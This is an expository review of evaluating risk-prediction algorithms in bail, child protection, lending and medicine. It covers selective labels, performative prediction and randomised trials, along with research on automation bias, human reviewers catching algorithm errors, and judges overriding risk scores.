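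The tool would also seem to overestimate risk, as EuroSCORE did when heart surgery improved. If an analyst responded by lowering the estimates, the agency would flag fewer people, some people who needed help would not get it, and the outcome would become more common again.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) proposes comparing predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The method combines a model of outcomes among untreated people with a model of who receives treatment, and it gives the right answer if either model is correct. It also needs records of why people were treated. If doctors acted on something they saw at the bedside but didn't record, the estimate will be wrong for the same reason that filling in outcomes fails in bail cases.

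### Withdrawal of life support

These problems can be serious even without an algorithm, as doctors' predictions after cardiac arrest show. Many patients remain in a coma after their heart restarts. If doctors think recovery is very unlikely, they and the family may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on the ethics of such decisions, points out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

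An analyst who counts the death as a success for the model may be rewarding a self-fulfilling prediction. Leaving the patient out of the analysis creates a selective labels problem instead.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. For 1,431 of them, the outcome with continued treatment was unknown. Most of these patients died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers asked 38 experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

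At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%). All the experts who reviewed a case agreed on this in only 227 cases, and at least one put the chance at 10% or more in 203. So most of these patients probably had little hope of recovery, but recording every death as inevitable would train a model to predict no chance of recovery for some patients who had a real one. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

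Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these expert estimates to compare prediction models. Some models had similar AUCs for patients with known outcomes but gave quite different estimates for patients whose outcomes were hidden by treatment decisions. A hospital choosing between them on AUC alone would have missed that difference. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

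Expert review can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the outcome data, but it can't settle them, because the experts are guessing too. It also takes a lot of time. Experts spent 1,032 hours on the reviews for Elmer and colleagues, or roughly 40 minutes per case.

### Models that shape their own training data

The errors can build up when an organisation retrains a model on outcomes that the model influenced. Researchers call this "performative prediction", meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the retrained model predicts an even higher risk for these customers. The bank could partly solve this by predicting each customer's risk of default at each interest rate, instead of a single risk.

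Selective labels can make retraining go badly wrong even if predictions don't affect behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Suppose a lender has two types of applicant, all of whom would repay, and its model rejects the type that makes up nine in ten applicants. The lender sees repayments only from the accepted type, so retraining strengthens the model's preference for that type. With complete data, retraining would remove the preference. The difference between a model retrained on selective labels and one retrained on complete data can be as large as the model's design allows.

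Valdrighi and colleagues suggest a more cautious way to retrain. The lender uses real outcomes for accepted applicants, and for rejected applicants it assumes the least favourable repayment rate within a plausible range. The resulting model stays within a limited distance of the one that complete data would produce, and that distance shrinks as the range narrows. In a lending simulation, the method closely matched retraining with every outcome known. In practice, a lender would need some evidence for the range, since a range of 0% to 100% always includes the true rate but provides almost no information.

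### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

An organisation that suspects its predictions are changing outcomes can test for this. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning "yes" and "no" predictions to cases at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. Because the predictions are random, a clear difference in outcomes must come from how people responded to them. The organisation can run this test while it is still collecting data, before training a model.

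Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases in each group, where a and b are the outcome rates after "yes" and "no" predictions:

cases per group = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

If "yes" predictions raise the outcome rate from 10% to 20%, the formula gives about 98 cases per group. If they raise it only to 13%, the formula gives about 870. At these minimum sizes, the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases.

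The simplest version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a warning helps some people and harms others, the effects could cancel out. The main obstacle is ethical. A website can show visitors random recommendations, but a hospital can't tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are dying to test whether the prediction itself increases deaths.

### Randomising decisions

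Making some decisions at random can reveal outcomes that selective labels would otherwise hide. A lender could approve a random one in 20 of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays, though some would default. A court that jails 2,600 people a year could release one in 20 of them at random and observe 130 outcomes, enough to estimate a 30% rate of missed court dates to within about 8 percentage points.

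Some of those 130 people might hurt someone, and the court would have knowingly released people it would normally consider too dangerous. Randomly jailing people whom a judge would release is even harder to defend, because it takes away their freedom for the sake of a study, and randomly withdrawing life support is out of the question.

Comparing lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, adds no new risk because the judges already differ, but it provides less information. Even the most lenient fifth of New York's judges jailed 17% of defendants, and the comparison cannot show what those defendants would have done if released.

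### Randomising who sees the score

A court can avoid releasing defendants at random by randomising which cases come with a score and leaving every decision to the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the Public Safety Assessment in randomly selected bail hearings. The judges chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant without a deposit.

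The design shows whether the score reduces errors, even though nobody knows what defendants given cash bail would have done without it. Let M be the share of all defendants whom judges release without a deposit and who then offend, J the share given cash bail, and p the unknown share who would offend if released without a deposit. The misses are M. The people given cash bail who would have offended make up p − M, so the false alarms are J − (p − M). Total errors are therefore 2M + J − p. Random assignment makes p the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's errors from the other's:

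difference in errors = 2 × (difference in M) + (difference in J)

Suppose that out of 1,000 cases without a score, judges require cash bail in 250 and release 120 people who go on to offend. Out of 1,000 cases with a score, the figures are 280 and 100. The difference in errors is 2 × (−20) + 30 = −10, so judges make 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the score. The total number of errors in each group is still unknown. This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but an analyst can give them different weights.

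The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant that his score was high, the defendant might behave differently, which would make the comparison unreliable. The trial also can't give an exact error rate for the algorithm acting alone, although Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate a range for the difference between its error rate and the judges'.

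This is much easier to defend ethically than random release, because the judge still decides every case. The risk to defendants is that some judges will decide without a score that might have helped them, or with one that might mislead them.

### Measuring final outcomes

When a model guides treatment, the most direct solution is to judge it mainly by what happens to patients rather than by its accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would reveal the harm that the AUC did not show, because 47.5% of patients whose doctors followed the model would survive six months, compared with 60% of the rest.

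A hospital could instead compare outcomes before and after it introduces a model, but other treatments and policies may have changed in the meantime. A trial exposes some patients to a policy that may be harmful, but introducing the model everywhere exposes more of them and leaves no comparison group for detecting the harm.

Trials are slow, however, and a hospital that retrains its model every six months cannot run a new trial each time. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose using an earlier trial to estimate a range for the updated model's effect. They run the new model on data from the trial's patients to see where it would have been right or wrong. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than an incorrect one, and that doctors are more likely to follow a model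 that performs well on the type of patient in front of them.

Trial data can disprove these assumptions but not confirm them, and Zhang and colleagues have so far tested the method only in a simulation. The method also assumes that a prediction cannot change the correct answer. This is reasonable when a model checks an X-ray for pneumonia, since the patient either has it or does not, but not when a model predicts whether a patient will survive and doctors use that prediction to decide whether to treat.

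## Do human reviewers notice when the algorithm is wrong?

In experiments, reviewers catch some of an algorithm's errors but accept many others, and few realise when a tool has become unreliable. They seem to do better when they have information the tool lacks, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. For example, a call screener might send a family for investigation because of a high score, without noticing that the criminal record behind it belongs to someone else. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a screener dismisses a worrying call because the score is low.

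A reviewer can accept a wrong prediction without showing automation bias. In the invented example from earlier sections, 600 of the 8,200 people the tool does not flag go on to have the outcome. If their files look just like those of the other 7,600, even a careful reviewer would accept the tool's prediction for them.

Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias mostly concerns tasks such as diagnosis and flying, where a correct answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts. Experiments on diagnosis may therefore overstate how readily a judge defers to a risk score. They may also overstate how well people can spot a wrong forecast, because the outcome is not yet known.

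### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before machine learning became common. She wrote about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator's remaining job is to step in when something unusual goes wrong. This is harder than the routine work, and the operator has less practice than someone who does the whole job every day.

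It is hard to stay alert while waiting for something to go wrong. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a caseworker can tick "score reviewed" on a form without noticing what the score is.

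Bainbridge also called checking "an impossible task" when an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff. However well they concentrate, the staff have no obvious way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject.

Later experiments measured how much more often people miss targets in images when the targets are rare. In one, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for professionals too, as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

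In the invented example, only 7% of unflagged cases are misses, so someone who reviewed them all would usually find no error. Errors are common among flagged cases, 78% of which are false alarms, so rarity is not the difficulty there. However, these experiments involved looking for objects in pictures, and reading a case file may not affect attention in the same way.

### Doctors with an unreliable aid

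*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a tool begins to fail. In the study, 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

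Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, when the system's was 90%, to 58% in the last. Half of the recordings in each block were normal, so guessing would have scored 50%. Later, participants did better than the system, which means they rejected some of its bad advice, but they did worse than doctors who judged the same recordings without the system.

In the last block, the system was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with the system whenever they made a mistake. They did so on 42% of the recordings in this block, although they would have made some of the same mistakes alone. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this.

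The participants never learned the right answers, so the only warning most of them had was how often they disagreed with the system. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and is equally likely to err whether the system is right or wrong. The two would disagree on about 2.6 of every ten recordings when the system is 90% accurate, and on 4.4 when it is 60% accurate. That difference is easy to overlook in a block of ten. A doctor who does notice it still has to work out whether the system has become less accurate or they have.

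Many participants seem to have doubted themselves. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the system's advice. Their confidence in these first judgments fell significantly, and sooner than their trust in the system, although the accuracy of the judgments did not fall significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgment instead of the system.

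The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and a slower decline could be even harder to notice. On the other hand, a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, unlike these participants. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from another recording, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the wrong advice alone.

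*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists in which accuracy fell by more. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
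|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Wrong advice has similar effects on real patients. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted about a quarter of the automated heart-tracing reports that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drugs.

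### Experts who change a right answer

Doctors in these experiments saw wrong advice much more often than they would from a good product. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead used a working AI system and the mistakes it naturally made. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task, this time seeing the system's estimates.

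A DNA test on tumour tissue needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the system's help, participants crossed the threshold to match the system. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7% of all 560. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

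The 7% figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was. In many of the 560 estimates, this error was impossible because the system was right or the participant's first answer was already wrong. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where wrong advice followed a correct first answer. But people often give different answers when asked to estimate the same thing twice, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, and no group repeated the task without the aid for comparison.

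The aid still made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An aid can therefore reduce the average error while pushing some estimates to the wrong side of a threshold that determines which tests a patient gets.

Participants gave the system's estimate almost as much weight as their own. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's judgment shifts towards a number they have just seen. With the countdown, participants did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors were larger, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. This difference is only suggestive, because there were 19 such cases in each condition. More experienced participants relied on the system less.

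### Stricter settings leave harder errors

Making an algorithm more accurate does not necessarily make its remaining errors easier to catch. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using face-recognition software that gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but those that remain are between people who look very much alike, at least by the software's measure.

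The researchers took four commercial face recognition algorithms and picked pairs of different people whom each algorithm would wrongly match at a lenient, medium or strict setting. They showed these pairs, along with some genuine matches, to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, with no time limit. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches chosen for the lenient setting and 21% of those chosen for the strict setting.

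The stricter setting still leaves far fewer false matches uncorrected. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. At a setting that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, it produces 1,000 false matches, and at the error rates in the experiment, reviewers would miss about 90. At a setting that allows one in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers would miss about two. But reviewers are less likely to correct any given false match at the stricter setting. The volunteers saw the most similar pairs in each range, so reviewers would probably do somewhat better with typical pairs.

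The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, which were among the least similar ones the software accepted. A reviewer who did the same would overturn many correct results along with the false ones.

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell the volunteers the software's results, so their experiment measures how hard the errors are to see, not automation bias. An officer who knows that the software has reported a match might accept more false matches than the volunteers did, while a trained examiner would probably accept fewer.

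The choice of software mattered too. In the strict range, volunteers accepted false matches from the worst of the four algorithms nearly twice as often as false matches from the best, although all four were about equally accurate. An agency that relies on human review therefore has a reason to test, before buying a product, how easily reviewers spot its errors.

Risk tools may have a similar problem. As a tool gets better at using case files, a larger share of its remaining errors will come from misleading files, and a reviewer who reads the same files is likely to be misled too.

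### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can resist wrong predictions comes from Allegheny County, where screeners were less likely to follow scores distorted by faulty database queries. In a fuller analysis of 10,946 referrals, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the displayed score was too low in 53% of cases, too high in 24% and correct in the rest. Some mismatches arose because the facts of a case later changed.

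Screeners were good at avoiding errors of omission. Under the rules at the time, a very high score for a child's removal from home triggered a flag on the referral, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, but screeners sent about the same share of these referrals for investigation whether or not the flag appeared.

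Screeners also distinguished between cases with similar displayed scores. In the original analysis, when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they were right, since the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

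This second comparison matters because the fault did not affect cases at random. Families with long histories had more data to lose, so cases with scores that were too low may have been riskier than their true scores suggested. The screeners could therefore have been responding to the seriousness of the call, without correcting for the error in the score. Even then, they would not have been simply following the score.

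The evidence on errors of commission is weaker. Screeners followed wrong flags less often (57%) than all the flags they saw (66%). But they investigated wrongly flagged referrals more often than unflagged ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, too few to settle the matter.

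None of this shows that screeners noticed the fault. Screeners who decided mainly from the call and the family's records, and gave the score only some weight, would have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault in the software. The doctors in the heart-sounds experiment also rejected some bad advice without realising that the system was failing. Correcting a decision is easier than recognising that the tool is faulty, so a fault may continue for a long time if an organisation relies on staff to report it.

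### What the screeners could see

Allegheny's screeners knew what the caller had said, which was not among the tool's inputs. They could also open the county's data system, where a family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records.

The participants in the medical experiments had little information that the system lacked. The pathologists saw the same tissue image, and the doctors heard the same recording. If a system misreads an ambiguous image, a person may find it ambiguous too. This lack of extra information probably explains much of the contrast between the laboratory results and Allegheny, although the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

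A later field experiment in child protection suggests that a tool can even lead staff to consider information it lacks. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that when workers had access to the tool, their discussions shifted towards topics that its inputs did not cover. The next section discusses whether decisions made this way lead to better outcomes for children.

The Allegheny result may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived, who have never worked without a score, would disregard it as readily as earlier screeners did. The result may also not apply to a court where the judge has a few minutes to decide and sees the same short record the tool uses.

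### Racial and economic gaps in Allegheny

The screeners' use of other information also affected which families the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with a simulation in which the tool decided alone, sending the highest-scoring cases for investigation until it matched the screeners' overall investigation rate.

| Share of cases sent for investigation | Referrals with a Black child | Other referrals | Poorer neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
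|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 58% | 57% |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 65% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the county introduced the tool, but would have been 15 points if decisions had followed the tool's score alone. The gap between neighbourhoods would have been 11 points instead of 1. Screeners did not follow the score more closely for one racial group than for another. The gaps were smaller because screeners based their decisions partly on things other than the score.

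The simulation used the scores that screeners saw, including the wrong ones, so the fault may account for part of the tool's larger gaps. A second team's paper, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), repeated the team's earlier work with updated data from the county and again found that the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did.

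These figures do not show which children needed help, so a smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better. Reviewers in other settings have widened gaps between groups, as a later section describes.

### Does it help to check every case?

Telling reviewers to check everything may not work well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four small workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on the answers it was likely to get wrong, or on students near a grade boundary.

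The workshops recorded participants' opinions of each approach, not how many errors they found. Reviewers can also concentrate on known weaknesses only after someone has found them, which usually requires checking outcomes or auditing many cases. A reviewer who follows this advice will be slow to discover a new kind of error.

### Explanations

Many designers hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the software explains its outputs. The Allegheny tool displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had also displayed its inputs, a screener who knew a family's history might have spotted a false zero. But screeners might equally have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, making errors of omission more likely.

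Existing experiments give little reason for confidence that reviewers notice when the algorithm is wrong. The pathologists' system marked the cells it had counted and showed examples to explain its reasoning, yet participants still abandoned 38 correct answers. All participants saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations reduced such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was right.

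An explanation is probably most useful when it states something the reviewer can check elsewhere. For example, a reviewer can easily compare "No previous referrals" with a family's record, but not a statement that the model gave 12% of its weight to housing history.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Making people commit to their own answer first, so that the machine's answer sways them less, did not help in the heart-sounds experiment, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that it would. Half of the participants answered before seeing the system's advice. In the last block, when the system was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice from the start.

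The method can fail because reviewers are free to change their first answer, and those who have lost confidence often will. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only 24 people, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier results for this kind of remedy as mixed. One experiment on heart sounds does not rule out the method for caseworkers who have information of their own.

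Recording the reviewer's first answer, even if it doesn't improve accuracy, lets the organisation see how often the tool changes people's minds and, once outcomes are known, whether the changes were for the better. Rosbach and colleagues could count the overturned judgments only because they had recorded what each participant thought without the aid.

### Training and experience

Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice in handling failures. She recommended that operators regularly do the job by hand or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses to particular faults.

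Experience offers some protection. When the algorithm's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as beginners, but they still gave the wrong rating in over half of cases. Experienced pathologists relied less on the system, while experience made no difference in the heart-sounds experiment. None of these experiments tested training to recognise an algorithm's errors, which is different from professional experience.

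### Planting known errors

Airports use a more direct method, software called Threat Image Projection. It inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

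In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in one display in ten. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was much more common and told the students afterwards whether a T had been present. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method increased false alarms.

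When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter helped them find that letter much more than the other. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to shapes resembling the planted letter, but that they did not examine more of the display. A reviewer trained on planted examples of one fault might therefore become no better at noticing a different one.

Other remedies for missing rare targets have done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

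Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The airport system avoids this problem by planting threats in bags rather than errors in the software. Planting wrong scores in a risk tool would be closer to what she warned against, and someone would have to intercept each one before it affected a family or defendant.

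A reviewer must also be able to recognise a planted error. An old case in which a defendant rated low-risk went on to offend is a poor test, because the low estimate may have been correct. A better test would replace part of a past case's record with zeros, as the Allegheny fault did, but leave the true history where a careful reviewer could find it.

An organisation would learn more from even a small test of this kind than from a count of overrides, which shows how often staff disagree with a tool but not whether they are right. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, their true detection rate for that kind of fault is probably between about 46% and 74%. Staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the organisation should mix the planted cases with ordinary ones without announcing them.

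## Do decisions improve when people can override the algorithm?

Whether overrides help depends on whether the results are compared with people's decisions alone or with the algorithm's. Suppose caseworkers make 30 mistakes in every 100 decisions when they work alone, and 24 when they see an algorithm's predictions but can override them. If they always followed the algorithm, they would make 20. Seeing the predictions improves the caseworkers' decisions, but their overrides lead to four more mistakes than following the algorithm would.

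A study of overrides has to compare decisions made by people alone, by people with the algorithm, and by the algorithm alone. Many studies compare only two of these. A court can show judges a score in some cases and withhold it in others, but it usually can't let software decide alone. Figures for how an algorithm would perform alone in a court or a child protection agency are therefore estimates.

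*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations were more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the AI, or when the task was to create something.

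This is a demanding standard. The caseworkers with 24 mistakes would fail it because the algorithm alone makes 20, even though using the algorithm helped them avoid six. The experiments also covered many kinds of task and used AI systems that are now more than three years old, so field studies are better evidence about judges and social workers.

### Overrides that only change the threshold

Overrides can reduce errors even when the reviewer has no skill. The invented tool from earlier sections flags 1,800 of 10,000 people, and 22% of its flags are right. If a reviewer cancelled 300 flags at random, about 233 of them would be false alarms and 67 would be people who go on to have the outcome. Total errors would fall from 2,000 to 1,834. The reviewer would only have made the system more lenient, which the agency could have done by raising the threshold.

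If the reviewer must keep the number of flags at 1,800 and replaces the 300 cancelled flags by flagging 300 people at random from those the tool did not flag, only about 22 of these people will have the outcome. False alarms and misses each rise by 45, and total errors rise to 2,090. With a fixed number of flags, overrides reduce errors only if the people a reviewer adds have the outcome more often than the people the reviewer removes.

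### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used a comparison of this kind to study 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The data covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. In each case the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Overall, 83% of defendants got out before trial.

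The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people will match it on this test, while one who disagrees about which defendants are risky will do better or worse, depending on which is more accurate, the judge or the algorithm.

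The researchers got around the problem of selective labels as Kleinberg and colleagues had, by relying on the fact that judges received cases more or less at random. They took all defendants at or below a given score and compared misconduct rates across judges who released different shares of that group. They then extended the trend to estimate the rate if a judge had released the whole group. Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the researchers usually did not have to extend the trend far beyond the data.

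Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. At the same release rate, the judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, or 24 more people for every 1,000 released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues reported the 90% figure again when they published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

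The judges also released people who were slightly riskier than the average defendant. Of those they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the researchers estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would do so if the court released everyone. Releasing everyone would still increase total misconduct, from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

The margin of error around the 69% figure runs from about 41% to 97%, so it is uncertain whether most judges did worse than chance. The 90% figure is more secure. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But this finding depends on comparing judges who saw similar defendants. Without that comparison, the data would be consistent with any figure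 from 0% to 98%.

The study is evidence that most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking. It does not show whether seeing the score made their decisions worse, because it did not observe judges working without the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, researchers could usually find no justification in the patients' data.

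### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also did not differ noticeably in experience, politics, sex or race. Only a background in law enforcement predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

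The main difference seems to have been how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a new model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the data available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the imitation, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The other judges did worse than the imitation, which suggests that the extra information misled them or they used it inconsistently.

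The judges got this information from a written report, not from watching the defendant in court. Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the defendant attended by video. The report included the scores, the charges and the defendant's housing, and sometimes warnings from a court officer, such as evidence of mental illness or a threat to a victim. Both groups of judges received the same kind of report.

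The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the officer's warnings, which were more informative. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment instead. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors.

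The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant before them. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, reports that these judges' release rate for other defendants was about 12 percentage points lower two work periods after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases.

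These comparisons are only suggestive because the researchers could not measure individual judges precisely. Their "better" group included every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably were worse. However, the difference between the groups lasted. A judge who was one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

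### One judge in Wisconsin

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions made with and without the Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests and found no significant change in the judge's errors when the score was available, either overall or for misses and false alarms separately. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

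The score had little effect on what the judge did. Without it, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Providing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Even a very good tool could not have prevented many errors by changing so few decisions.

The trial also appears to have tested only one judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the score, and *Better Together?* states that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated a single judge. That limits what other courts can learn from the trial. In the mid-Atlantic city, one judge in ten had a misconduct rate at least 6.6 points higher than the best tenth of judges. The Dane County judge could have been unusually good or bad at using a score, and more cases from that judge would not show how other judges would respond.

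Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated a range for how the score alone would have compared with the judge. Following the score in every case would have produced clearly more false alarms than the judge did, meaning people given cash bail who would not have been arrested again. The difference in misses was too uncertain to show whether the score or the judge did better. Llama 3, a language model since superseded, showed the same pattern when given the same facts about each defendant.

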